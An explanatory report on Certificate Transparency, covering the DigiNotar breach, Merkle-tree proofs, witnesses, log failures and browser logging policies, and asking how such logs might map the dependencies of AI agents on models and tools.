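# Certificate Transparency as a model for public logs of AI agents, models and tools

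## Web certificates, AI agents and the problem of seeing who relies on whom

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Engineers at Google began work on it after intruders obtained false certificates from two certificate-issuing companies in 2011, and they published its specification in 2013. Anyone can read the logs, and a log operator who alters or removes an old entry leaves evidence that outsiders can find. A bank or a government office can therefore learn whether a company it has never dealt with has issued a certificate in its name to an impostor.

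AI agents raise a related problem. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling other software. One firm's agent may depend on a model run by a second company and on tools supplied by several others, and outsiders have few ways to find out which agents rely on which models and tools. A public log might show some of these dependencies before a shared model or tool fails. How much it could show depends on what CT does for the web, which is narrower than its name suggests.

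### What a certificate does

Encryption alone does not tell a browser whose server it has reached. Anyone who controls part of the network between a customer and a bank can answer in the bank's place, and the customer will then have an encrypted connection to the attacker. A certificate solves this problem by binding a domain name to a public key in a small file. The site's operator keeps the mathematically linked private key secret. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate and performs a calculation that only the holder of the private key can perform.

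Anyone could write such a file, so someone else has to sign it. A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that checks whether an applicant controls a domain and then signs a certificate confirming it. Browsers and operating systems carry a list, called the root store, of the CAs whose signatures they accept. Each browser or operating-system maker runs a root program to decide which CAs to include.

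The weakness is that a browser accepts a valid signature from any CA on its list and, with few exceptions, does not check whether the domain's owner chose that CA. Even if a Canadian bank has bought its certificates from one company for twenty years, a browser will still accept a certificate for the bank's domain from a CA on another continent. In August 2020, Firefox accepted root certificates from 52 organizations and Windows from 101. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) points out that a single CA that goes bad puts everyone at risk. Site owners therefore cannot protect themselves by choosing a careful CA.

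### The DigiNotar compromise

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that started in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold website certificates, issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and supplied certificates for Dutch government services. The fullest account of its collapse is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), by investigators at the security company Fox-IT. They found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held its CA servers on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder compromised all eight CA servers. The investigators listed 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more.

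The list included 26 certificates for all of Google's subdomains, 25 for the CIA's website, 22 for Skype and 14 for the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), an interim report written in the first week, reported 344 certificates with a domain name. The other 187 carried the names of rival CAs, though Prins thought these were ordinary certificates that could not be used to sign others.

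DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. The test found certificates that matched nothing in the company's back-office records. DigiNotar revoked 128 that day and 204 more over the next eight days, and by the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the incident. They did not tell Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, although some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* lists this failure to notify Mozilla first among the reasons for dropping the company.

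The clean-up had missed one of the Google certificates. From 4 August somebody used it on a large scale against people in Iran, who typed a Google address and landed on a fake Google site. The attacker had most likely corrupted the address records that Iranian internet providers relied on. Before accepting a certificate, many browsers check the issuing CA's status server to see whether the CA has revoked it. DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times for this certificate, to queries from 298,140 internet addresses, and about 95% of the queries came from Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat the address count as a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never made the check.

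On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted on a Google support forum that Chrome was showing a certificate warning. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening, fifty days after the intruder made it. Within a week the Dutch government and most browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar, and on 20 September a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt.

### Why the victims could not see it

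For the people in Iran, the false certificate passed the standard checks. A CA on the browser's list had signed it, and the status server returned "good". That response was very weak evidence that the certificate was valid, because the standard at the time prescribed it even for a serial number the CA did not recognize. Prins reports that this serial number was missing from the CA system's records.

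Google, which owned the name, also had little chance of noticing the certificate, because the attacker presented it only to the people under attack and Google had no list of DigiNotar's certificates to consult. DigiNotar had no reliable list either. It generally kept its log files on servers that the intruder controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering, so fraudulent certificates could have been issued even if the logs showed no suspicious entries.

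Chrome caught the certificate because Google had built an extra check into the browser for certificates for Google's sites. The blogging service WordPress.com, whose name was on 26 of the false certificates, had no browser of its own to build such a check into. Daniel Veditz, replying to readers under Mozilla's post, wrote that Google's hardcoding of the check "doesn't scale".

Outside inspection had not helped either. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, an independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year against the European standard for CAs. Such an audit can test a company's procedures, and perhaps should have caught the weak password that gave access to all of DigiNotar's CA servers, but it does not give Google a list of the certificates issued in Google's name.

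An attack on the CA Comodo four months earlier had ended much better. An intruder used the account of one of Comodo's partner firms to obtain nine false certificates, for Google, Yahoo, Skype and others. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) records that an internal check at Comodo found them almost at once. Comodo told the browser makers, and Mozilla blocked the certificates. The two cases differ in several ways, but this one ended better largely because the CA noticed quickly and told others. Before CT, whether anyone else learned of a false certificate depended mostly on whether the company that issued it noticed and disclosed it.

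### Detection, not prevention

CT removes much of that dependence. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies logs that let interested parties, particularly those named in certificates, detect when a CA has issued a certificate wrongly. The logs do not prevent wrongful issuance, and the specification leaves the domain owner's response to "existing business mechanisms".

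Five parties take part in Certificate Transparency. Suppose a shop wants a certificate for its website. The shop, as *domain owner*, applies to a *CA*, which checks that the shop controls the domain and sends the new certificate's details to a *log*. The log's server returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. The CA passes the certificate and the promise to the shop, whose server presents both to every visitor's *browser*, and the browser rejects a certificate without a promise. A *monitor*, which may be the shop itself or a service it hires, reads every new entry in the log and picks out those for the shop's domain. If the shop finds a certificate it never ordered, it can complain to the CA and to the root programs. The parties do not have to trust the log operator, because the log is a tree of hashes, which makes tampering detectable.

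If this scheme had been in place during the DigiNotar attack, browsers that required logging would have rejected the intruder's Google certificate unless it was logged, and logging would have made it public. The intruder made the certificate 25 days before the mass attack began, which is ample time for a monitor at Google to find it. But Google would have had to be watching the logs, and DigiNotar or the browser makers would have had to act. An attacker who struck within hours of obtaining the certificate might well have finished before anyone noticed it or acted.

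The log also contains nothing that marks an entry as false. The CIA certificates from DigiNotar would have looked like any other entry, and only the CIA knew for certain that it had not ordered them. People detect false certificates in CT by comparing a complete public list with their private knowledge of what should be on it. Anyone who proposes copying CT has to specify who would have that knowledge.

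### A purchasing agent and the parts it relies on

In a hypothetical example, a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy its timber, screws and varnish. When stock runs low, the agent sends a description of the situation to a language model that an AI company runs on its own computers. The model's reply determines the agent's next step. The agent then looks up prices through one outside company's catalogue service and pays through another's payment service.

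The model here is a particular *model version*, meaning one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produced) or one fixed configuration in which the AI company serves them. If the company replaces that version, the agent may behave differently even though the furniture maker has changed nothing. The catalogue and the payment service each have a *tool endpoint*, a network address at which an agent calls an outside service. Many endpoints use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools to agents and for calling those tools.

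The agent thus relies on the model version and the two endpoints. Each link is called a *dependency edge*, after the diagrams in which engineers draw an arrow from a component to whatever it needs. There may be other edges that the furniture maker does not know about. For example, the catalogue company might use the same model version to interpret search requests. Even if the furniture maker had arranged a second model for its agent, an outage of the first could still take down the catalogue.

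*Ecosystem visibility* is how well someone outside a company can find out which agents, model versions and tool endpoints are in use, who is responsible for them, and how they rely on one another. Visibility is poor in the example. The furniture maker knows its own three dependencies but not the catalogue company's. The AI company knows which customers call its model, but may not know what they use the answers for or whether they have a substitute. The payment company receives payment requests and may not know that a model is involved.

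*Exposure* is how much of an organization's or a population's activity would be affected if a given component failed or an attacker took control of it. Say the furniture maker places 200 orders a month, 180 through the agent and 20 by telephone. All 180 go through the payment service, but only 60 need the catalogue, because the rest go to suppliers that have agreed fixed prices. The furniture maker's exposure is 90% of its orders for the payment service and 30% for the catalogue, although a diagram would show identical arrows for both. Measuring a whole industry's exposure would require doing this calculation across many firms and allowing for those that share a component without knowing it.

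### Three questions for a log

People who want a public log for AI may want answers to different questions. Some may want to know what exists, including which agents operate under the furniture maker's name, which model versions are in service and which endpoints offer the catalogue. Others may want to know who is answerable, including which company operates the agent and whom a supplier should call when the agent orders four thousand litres of varnish. Others may want to know who depends on a model version, and so whose work would stop or go wrong if the AI company withdrew it.

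CT was designed to show which certificates exist and who is answerable for them. Under the specification, public CAs are expected to log all their new certificates, which produces a list of what exists. The log must also keep the whole chain of signatures from each certificate up to a recognized CA because, as Laurie and colleagues explain, a CA could otherwise avoid blame by submitting only part of the chain.

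The DigiNotar case also raised the question of what depends on a CA. Once the browser makers had decided to drop the company, somebody had to find everyone who was using its certificates. Mozilla worked with its Dutch translators and a digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, to contact site operators individually, using certificate data that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had gathered. The Dutch government at first asked Mozilla to spare the certificates for government services, then audited DigiNotar and changed its mind. Lawyers, notaries and ministries used DigiNotar's certificates in their daily work, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that the effect of revocation had to be judged case by case. The government certificates were revoked on 28 September and most of the other public ones on 1 November. Even then, the tax administration kept its own in use, with extra safeguards.

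Complete CT logs would have shortened part of that search. A certificate names its issuer and its domain, so anyone could have listed the sites with DigiNotar certificates. The logs would not have shown which notaries filed through which sites, or what those notaries could do instead. A log entry for the purchasing agent would show even less if it recorded only the agent's name, its version and the furniture maker as operator, because it would not identify the model or the two tools the agent uses.

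## How an append-only log proves what it holds

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. CT uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to write a file that matches a given hash. Someone who has kept the 32-byte hash of a huge file can therefore check years later whether a copy is still exact.

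CT logs use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash depends on every entry beneath it. A single hash over the whole log would expose any change, but readers would have to download the entire log to check it. They also could not tell an addition from an alteration, because both would change the hash.

### Building the tree

RFC 6962, the 2013 specification by Laurie and colleagues, defines the tree with two rules. In the formulas below, H is SHA-256 and || joins two strings end to end.

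- Leaf hash of an entry = H(0x00 || entry)
- Hash of a pair = H(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

The first rule puts a byte with the value zero in front of an entry and hashes the result. The second puts a byte with the value one in front of two neighbouring hashes and hashes the result. Applying the second rule level by level leaves one hash at the top. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below that number, the right branch holds the rest, and each branch is divided the same way. The number of entries therefore determines the shape of the tree.

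The two prefixes prevent a forgery. Without them, a log with two entries whose leaf hashes are a and b would have the top hash H(a || b). A log with a single entry, consisting of the 64 bytes of a followed by b, would have the same top hash, so a dishonest operator could claim either list as the log's contents. With the prefixes, the hash input starts with a one for the two-entry log and a zero for the single-entry log, so the top hashes differ.

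The specification gives an example with seven entries, numbered here from 0 to 6. The letters are hashes.

```
                 top
              /       \
          k               l
        /   \           /   \
      g       h       i       j
     / \     / \     / \      |
    a   b   c   d   e   f     |
    |   |   |   |   |   |     |
    0   1   2   3   4   5     6
```

Here a is the leaf hash of entry 0, g is the hash of the pair a and b, and k is the hash of the pair g and h. Entry 6 has no entry to pair with, so its leaf hash j moves up a level unchanged.

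At regular intervals the log's software signs a *tree head*, a statement of the time, the number of entries and the top hash. Readers check everything else against these signed statements.

### Proving that an entry is in the tree

Suppose a reader has a copy of entry 3 and a signed tree head for the seven entries, and wants to know whether the tree contains the entry. The log's server sends an *inclusion proof* consisting of three hashes: c, g and l. The reader then makes four calculations:

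1. Hash entry 3 with the zero prefix, which gives d.
2. Combine c with d, which gives h.
3. Combine g with h, which gives k.
4. Combine k with l, which gives the top hash.

If the result equals the top hash in the signed tree head, entry 3 is in the tree. Each hash in the proof stands in for entries the reader has not seen: c for entry 2, g for entries 0 and 1, and l for entries 4 to 6. To fake a proof for an entry that is not in the tree, an operator would have to find other inputs that produce the same top hash, which SHA-256 makes infeasible.

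An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log with a billion entries has 30 levels, because 2 to the power of 30 is slightly more than a billion. Its inclusion proofs therefore need at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

### Proving that nothing old has changed

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains one entry at one moment. A reader who saw the log when it had three entries also wants to know whether those three are still there, in the same order, now that it has seven. The old tree's top hash was the hash of g and c, because g covered entries 0 and 1, and entry 2, whose hash is c, had no neighbour yet. The *consistency proof* from three entries to seven consists of c, d, g and l.

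| Hash | Entries it covers | Needed for the old top hash | Needed for the new top hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2 | yes | yes |
| d | 3 | no | yes |
| g | 0 and 1 | yes | yes |
| l | 4, 5 and 6 | no | yes |

The reader combines g with c and compares the result with the old tree head. The reader then combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the new top hash, and compares that with the new tree head. If both match, the two trees contain the same first three entries, because both calculations use the same g and c.

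If the operator had altered entry 1 in the meantime, its leaf hash b would have changed, and so would g. The two tree heads would then require different values of g, so no single value could pass both comparisons. A consistency proof for a billion entries takes at most 31 hashes, and some are much shorter. The proof from four entries to seven is just l, because the old top hash, k, is still part of the tree.

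### From precertificate to log entry

Most certificates contain their proof of logging, so the CA needs that proof from the log before it can finish the certificate. But the log needs a certificate to record before it can provide the proof. CT solves this with a *precertificate*. These are the steps for the shop in the earlier example.

1. The CA writes a precertificate. It has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA's signature on it is binding: a wrongly issued precertificate counts as a wrongly issued certificate.
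2. The CA submits the precertificate to one or more logs, together with the chain of certificates that links it to a recognized CA. Each log's server checks the signatures in the chain.
3. The server immediately returns its signed promise, which is called a *signed certificate timestamp* (SCT). The time allowed for adding the certificate is the log's *maximum merge delay*.
4. The CA replaces the marker with the SCTs it has collected, signs the final certificate and sends it to the shop.
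5. When a customer visits, the browser takes the SCTs out again, reconstructs the contents that each log signed, and checks the signatures with public keys it already has. It does not contact the log, so the page loads without delay.
6. Before the maximum merge delay runs out, the log's software adds the entry to the tree and signs a new tree head. Anyone who has the certificate can then ask for an inclusion proof.

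The merge delay is conventionally 24 hours (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). During that time, an attacker can use a false certificate that no monitor can yet find. The browser in step 5 therefore has only a signed promise, because the entry may not be in the tree yet. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, from the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, formally replaced the 2013 specification and lets servers send proofs along with SCTs, but CAs still submit certificates in the older format.

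### Who may add an entry

Anyone may submit a certificate to a log, but the log's server must refuse any certificate whose chain does not end in a CA on the log's published list. This rule makes every entry traceable to a CA and keeps out spam. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, explained in reply to a reader's question under *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that anyone can generate unlimited certificates without a CA's signature and could otherwise fill a log with them.

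The rule works because browser makers already decide which CAs to recognize, and getting a certificate from one of those CAs takes some effort. But it also prevents a company from publicly logging certificates it signs for its own internal machines. Laurie and colleagues asked readers to suggest another way to control spam so that logs could accept such certificates. A log in a field without recognized issuers would also need another way to control spam.

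### Two histories from one log

Both proofs connect an entry or an old tree head to a particular new tree head. They do not show that everyone has received the same tree head, so a log operator could still show different histories to different readers. This is called a *split view*.

Suppose an operator prepares two versions of the seven-entry tree that differ only in entry 3. Monitors see a harmless certificate there, while one victim sees a false certificate for the victim's bank. The operator signs a tree head for each version. The inclusion proof for entry 3 is c, g and l in both versions, and it passes in both because each reader combines it with a different entry 3 and gets the top hash signed for that version. Both versions also extend the old tree of three entries correctly, so a reader who remembers that tree gets a valid consistency proof for either one.

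The deception fails once somebody compares the two tree heads. They have the same number of entries but different top hashes, and both carry the operator's signature, so the operator cannot deny having signed them. The operator also has to keep the two audiences apart permanently, because no consistency proof can join the two branches.

An easier way for an operator to hide a certificate is to sign an SCT and never add the certificate to any tree. This works because browsers check SCTs and not inclusion proofs. An attacker who has stolen a log's signing key can do the same without the operator's knowledge. No one will notice that the entry is missing until someone who has received the SCT asks for it.

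### Gossip between clients

Laurie and colleagues expected all users of a log to *gossip*, or exchange the tree heads they had received. A victim's browser would eventually pass its tree head to someone who had seen the other version. The specification left the method to a later document, which engineers drafted but browsers never adopted. The Sigsum project, which designed a simpler log for signed software and other data, lists the need for "a gossip protocol that suits the web" among CT's burdens.

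Privacy is part of the difficulty. Asking a stranger whether a log contains a certificate for a particular clinic's website reveals that the person asking has visited it. Monitors compare what they see and report problems on a public mailing list, but an operator who wants to deceive one person can show every known monitor the same version of the log and show that person a different one.

### Chrome's samples

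Chrome checks a small share of the SCTs it receives against Google's knowledge of the logs. In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) wrote that Chrome users who had chosen the "enhanced" level of Safe Browsing, its protection against dangerous sites, were already sharing such samples. He proposed extending the checks to most other users, and described the resulting system in October 2023 in the discussion *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*. At the enhanced level, Chrome sends Google the certificate, the SCTs and the site's name for each sampled connection. At the default level, it first sends a query that could match any of several SCTs, and uploads the details only if Google should know the SCT but does not. Chrome does not run these checks for users who have turned Safe Browsing off.

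Chrome samples one connection in 10,000 for SCT auditing, according to Chris Thompson, a Chrome engineer who replied in Lehmkuhl's (2024) discussion *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. He said that a browser at the default level can send at most three full reports in its lifetime, and that most users would make few checks or none. The system has nevertheless found SCTs for certificates that were missing from logs, including a case at the Sabre 2025h1 log.

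The sampling rate determines which attacks Chrome is likely to catch. If each of the 298,140 addresses in the DigiNotar attack had made one connection in Chrome with an unlogged certificate, Chrome would have sampled about 30 of them. If an attacker used such a certificate against 50 people, once each, Chrome would have about a 0.5% chance of sampling any of those connections. In his reply to Lehmkuhl, DeBlasio likewise said that the system works for finding unintended faults in logs but is not effective against a targeted attack.

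A much higher rate would reduce users' privacy somewhat. Lehmkuhl pointed out that most page visits go to a few popular sites, so Google could usually narrow a default-level query down to about two sites. DeBlasio accepted the point but thought the loss of privacy was small at the current rate. He also wrote that a useful increase would have to be several orders of magnitude. In *SCT Auditing*, Heimberger reviews a possible solution called private information retrieval, in which a server answers a query without learning which record the user wanted. The schemes she compares need queries of tens of kilobytes to about three megabytes, and some require the server to store data for each user. The current browser practices she lists include lookups through an intermediary and no auditing at all.

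### Witnesses

A *witness* is an independent party that countersigns tree heads. It stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof from the old to the new, and signs only if the proof passes. In the seven-entry example, a witness that had signed the monitors' version would refuse to sign the victim's version. If browsers required the witness's signature, the victim's browser would reject the false history without contacting anyone else to check it.

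A single witness could collude with the operator or lose its key, so designers ask for signatures from some minimum number of a fixed group. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends this arrangement to ensure that everyone sees the same log. The minimum has to be more than half the group. With ten witnesses and a minimum of three, an operator could get enough signatures for two different histories by showing each to a separate set of three witnesses. With a minimum of six, any two sets of signers share at least two witnesses, who would have to break their own rule by signing both histories. Witnesses cannot stop an operator from giving monitors an old tree head, so monitors have to check the date of the one they receive.

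Witnesses do not examine the entries, so the same witness can serve logs of certificates, software packages or anything else. An early network of this kind covered logs for the Go programming language, Android software and computer firmware, among others. Its successor consists of 15 small dedicated devices held by volunteers around the world. One Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all the devices, and Transparency.dev wants more organizations to run their own networks.

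Witnesses are still at the trial stage. Google has witnesses for development and for staging, the last round of tests before regular service, and is preparing a production one. IPng Networks, a small log operator, also runs test and staging witnesses and lists its production witness as under construction, with no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness and warns that it is likely to run into bugs. Browsers do not use witness signatures when they check SCTs. Web certificates therefore rely on Chrome's samples and the monitors' comparisons to expose a dishonest log, and a careful attack on a few people could well escape both.

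### One wrong bit

Most of the log failures on record look like accidents. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor reported that the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, run by the CA DigiCert, did not produce the top hash in the log's signed tree head. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. He calculated the entry's correct leaf hash, changed its bits one at a time, and found that changing a single bit in the first byte gave a hash that was in the tree. The likely cause was faulty hardware or a cosmic ray striking the computer's memory before the software signed the tree head.

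DigiCert could not repair the log. Finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash was infeasible, and correcting the hash would have required signing a second top hash for a tree size it had already signed, which would look like a split view. O'Brien (2021) therefore called the error non-recoverable in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*. Web users noticed nothing because certificates carry SCTs from more than one log in case a log fails, and browsers still give some weight to SCTs that a retired log issued while it was in good standing.

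Outsiders found one wrong bit among more than 65 million entries, but the design that let them find it makes no allowance for such an error. Cloudflare, which also runs logs, points out that even a software update can be fatal to a log. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases a log had issued an SCT but never added the certificate. In four it had published inconsistent tree heads. Ayer traces some of those to operators' mistakes, such as using a production log's key for a test log or mishandling a database recovery.

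He attributes one of the 23 failures to a security compromise and none to deliberate deception, though he could not establish the cause of four. Log operators may be honest, or the risk of exposure may deter them, but a split view aimed at a few victims may also have gone undetected.

The most common cause of log failures that Ayer found was the gap between promising to add a certificate and adding it. This gap caused six failures, and probably the four unexplained ones too. Software that returns an SCT before updating the tree can fall behind or lose the certificate. Ayer recommends that a log return an SCT only after it has signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry.

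### The cost of a log and the static design

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit CA that issues most of the world's publicly trusted certificates and also runs logs. Aas writes that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed during 2013. Its older logs stored their entries in databases, with a new database for every six months, and each database grew to between 7 and 10 terabytes. The yearly cloud bill was "approaching seven figures". Let's Encrypt planned to stop adding entries to these logs on 30 November 2025 and to shut them down on 28 February 2026. Its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now describes them in the past tense.

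Serving readers is part of the expense. Monitors that try to download everything can overload the database, so operators limit how fast anyone may read. In May 2026 DigiCert gave nine days' notice that it would shut down several old logs. In the discussion that Roos (2026) had opened for DigiCert, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who helps archive logs, calculated that copying either of two of them would take four million requests, or about a month and a half at the permitted speed as he understood it. At that speed, both would have closed before an outsider could copy them. DigiCert then postponed closing those two and raised the limit, and he had both copies within days.

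Valsorda had proposed a cheaper design in 2023. A *static* log stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each with 256 entries or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. The server only delivers files, which any web server or storage service can do, instead of computing an answer for each reader. Other computers can copy the files and pass them on. The software also holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree in a batch, and only then returns the SCT, the order Ayer recommends. McPherrin's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* reports on a year's trial of Sunlight, Valsorda's program for running such logs. A single server comfortably handled all submissions to each of Let's Encrypt's three trial logs, and Valsorda put the cost of his own log at around $10,000 a year.

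The new design has had failures too. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records that IPng Networks started a static log of that name in August 2025 and retired it on 8 September, after a software bug put incorrect data into the tree at two entries. A milder incident affected one of Valsorda's logs in August 2026, when somebody who copies certificates from log to log began submitting between 100 and 400 a second. The usual rate was about 20. The rule against unknown CAs did not block these submissions because the certificates were genuine, and the log rejected most submissions for half an hour. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, reports that readers noticed no change and that every certificate the log had accepted was added on time. He writes that the same kind of slowdown in older designs had led to broken promises to add certificates on time.

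The monitoring service MerkleMap says in *Static Certificate Transparency* that it will not support static logs. It disputes the cost argument for them, calculating that 20 terabytes of database storage at Amazon's list price comes to $27,600 a year and that the whole database should cost no more than $200,000. Aas attributes the expense to the large machines and fast disks that a busy database needs, as well as to storage, but he gives no breakdown, so outsiders cannot resolve the dispute. MerkleMap also objects that Chrome's market position is driving the move to static logs without review by a standards body.

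Its technical objection is that a reader cannot request an inclusion proof from a static log by sending an entry's hash. The older design allowed this, but in a static log the reader needs the entry's position to fetch the right files. Static logs write the position into the SCT, as Aas explains, so anyone who has the SCT can find the entry. Someone who has only the hash needs a monitor that has indexed the log. That seems a modest loss for most users, but it shifts work from log operators to monitors. Every monitor also has to change its software, and McPherrin warns that those that do not will see only part of the record. According to Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), Let's Encrypt began preferring static logs on 27 March 2026. DigiCert, GoDaddy and some other large CAs were still using the older kind in early April, so for now a monitor needs to read both.

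### False entries and missing entries

The proofs show what the log contains, not whether its entries are true. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates the checks that an operator is behaving correctly from the check that the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people who have done some of the checks often believe they have done them all. A false certificate for a bank has a valid inclusion proof once it enters the tree, and so does a certificate in which the CA's staff typed the wrong company name.

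*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system with the same limit. The software records an AI agent's calls to models and tools, signs the record and enters it in a Merkle tree. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, it detected all three kinds of tampering that he tried on finished records. But he states that a person who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

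The mathematics also cannot show that a log is complete. A consistency proof guarantees that nobody has removed an entry, but it does not cover certificates that nobody submitted. If a CA issued a certificate in secret, its logs would still pass every check described here. So would a tree built from NovaFabric's records, which captured on average about 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario was supposed to produce, because the software does not yet record some kinds of event.

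## How browsers made logging compulsory

A CA has little reason of its own to submit certificates to a log, because logging takes extra work and exposes the CA's mistakes, while most of the benefit goes to others. DigiCert was the first CA to take part, in September 2013, three months after the specification came out. But voluntary logging by careful CAs would not have helped much, because an intruder could look for a CA that did not log.

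Browser makers gave CAs a reason to log certificates. If a public site's certificate comes without proof that it was logged, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning. The Certificate Transparency guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, advises people who get this error to ask the CA's sales or support staff for a working replacement. A shop whose pages won't load is likely to complain to its CA and, if that fails, switch to another one.

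### From one class of certificate to all of them

Google first required logging in 2015, according to DigiCert, for extended-validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the legal identity of the organization behind the site. If such a certificate wasn't logged, Chrome at first only stopped displaying the company's name beside the address, and the site still loaded. In June 2016 Google extended the requirement to all new certificates from Symantec, a CA that had issued certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. In April 2018 it extended the requirement to new certificates from every public CA.

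Apple introduced its own requirement later that year. Firefox did not start checking until version 135 on desktop computers, released on 4 February 2025, and version 145 on Android, released on 11 November 2025. For almost seven years, Firefox would accept an unlogged certificate that Chrome rejected. By then, CAs had long been logging certificates to satisfy Chrome's requirement, so Mozilla's change probably broke few sites.

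### How many SCTs, and from which logs

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* sets three conditions for SCTs that come inside a certificate:

- A certificate valid for 180 days or less needs SCTs from two different logs. A longer-lived one needs SCTs from three.
- At least two of the SCTs must come from logs with different operators.
- At least one of the logs must be in good standing when the browser checks. Chrome may have retired the others, provided they issued their SCTs before it did so.

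The second condition prevents a single dishonest log operator from getting an unlogged certificate past Chrome. The third keeps sites working when a log fails. Suppose the shop's 90-day certificate has SCTs from logs run by DigiCert and Let's Encrypt. The certificate remains valid if Chrome retires DigiCert's log, but the shop needs a new certificate if Chrome retires both logs.

A server can also send SCTs separately from the certificate when a browser connects. Chrome then requires two SCTs from logs in good standing run by different operators, whatever the certificate's lifetime. Most server software does not support this method, so CAs normally put the SCTs in the certificate.

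Android's policy uses the same numbers. Apple introduced the 180-day threshold in 2021. Hardenize, a service that tests websites' security, reported that some developers had taken 180 days to mean six calendar months, which can be up to 184 days. GlobalSign and other CAs had therefore issued certificates with one SCT too few, and these were due to stop working on Apple devices with iOS 14.6 and macOS 11.4. Google adopted Apple's numbers in 2022. The three-SCT rule will soon no longer affect any certificates, because the industry is moving to a maximum certificate lifetime of 47 days in 2029, as the security newsletter Feisty Duck notes.

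### Certificates outside the logs

These conditions determine which certificates a browser accepts, not which ones a CA may issue. Under Google's CT policy, a CA does nothing wrong by issuing a certificate that fails them, but the certificate will not work in Chrome. Until June 2026, CAs could therefore legitimately supply unlogged certificates. DigiCert let customers opt out of logging, and some did so to keep a domain name out of public logs for branding, privacy or network security reasons. For example, a company might not want competitors to learn the name of an unannounced product.

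Unlogged certificates still worked in any software that did not check for SCTs, so the logs were a nearly complete list of the certificates meant for browsers, but not of all the certificates that public CAs had signed. A bank that found nothing suspicious in the logs could not rule out that someone held a false certificate in its name.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) closes most of this gap. It applies to certificates for servers that use TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. Since 15 June 2026, a CA must log each precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognizes before it issues the corresponding certificate. The earlier wording only recommended logging each precertificate within 24 hours of issuing it. The requirement covers every CA whose certificates lead back to Chrome's root store, even for certificates that customers don't intend to use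 with a browser.

Chrome's policy states that CAs *must* log precertificates and *should* log final certificates within 24 hours, although DigiCert's documentation tells customers that both are required. The difference rarely matters to a domain owner, because the precertificate already shows the domain and the issuer. Read literally, the policy would let a CA issue a certificate without a precertificate and never log it, breaking only a recommendation. Few CAs would have a reason to do this, since they normally need a precertificate to get SCTs for the final certificate. DigiCert now logs every public certificate, including those it issues for tests.

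A CA that logs a precertificate in one log and includes only that log's SCT in the certificate meets the June requirement, but Chrome will still reject the certificate because it requires at least two SCTs.

The policy exempts CAs that a company runs for its own internal machines and that browsers do not trust by default, as well as certificates that servers use to identify visitors. It makes no exception for customers who want privacy. DigiCert removed its logging opt-out on 1 June 2026 and now directs those customers to private CAs, which suit internal systems but not public websites.

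A CA that breaks the policy has to report the breach on Mozilla's public bug tracker, and Google can then restrict the CA or remove it from Chrome's root store. CAs have to report even breaches that have little effect. For example, the same version of the policy gave CAs until 15 June to state in their own policy documents that they follow Chrome's. Let's Encrypt knew about the deadline but missed it, and aaron (2026) filed a public incident report on its behalf.

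The June requirement works only when a CA controls its own systems. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar would ignore it, so people still depend on software that refuses certificates without SCTs.

### Software that does not check

| Software | Does it reject public certificates that lack the required SCTs? |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes, unless an administrator has changed the setting or Chrome has gone 70 days without a new list of logs |
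| Safari, and apps that use Apple's own networking software | Yes, automatically |
| Firefox on desktop computers | Since version 135 |
| Firefox for Android | Since version 145 |
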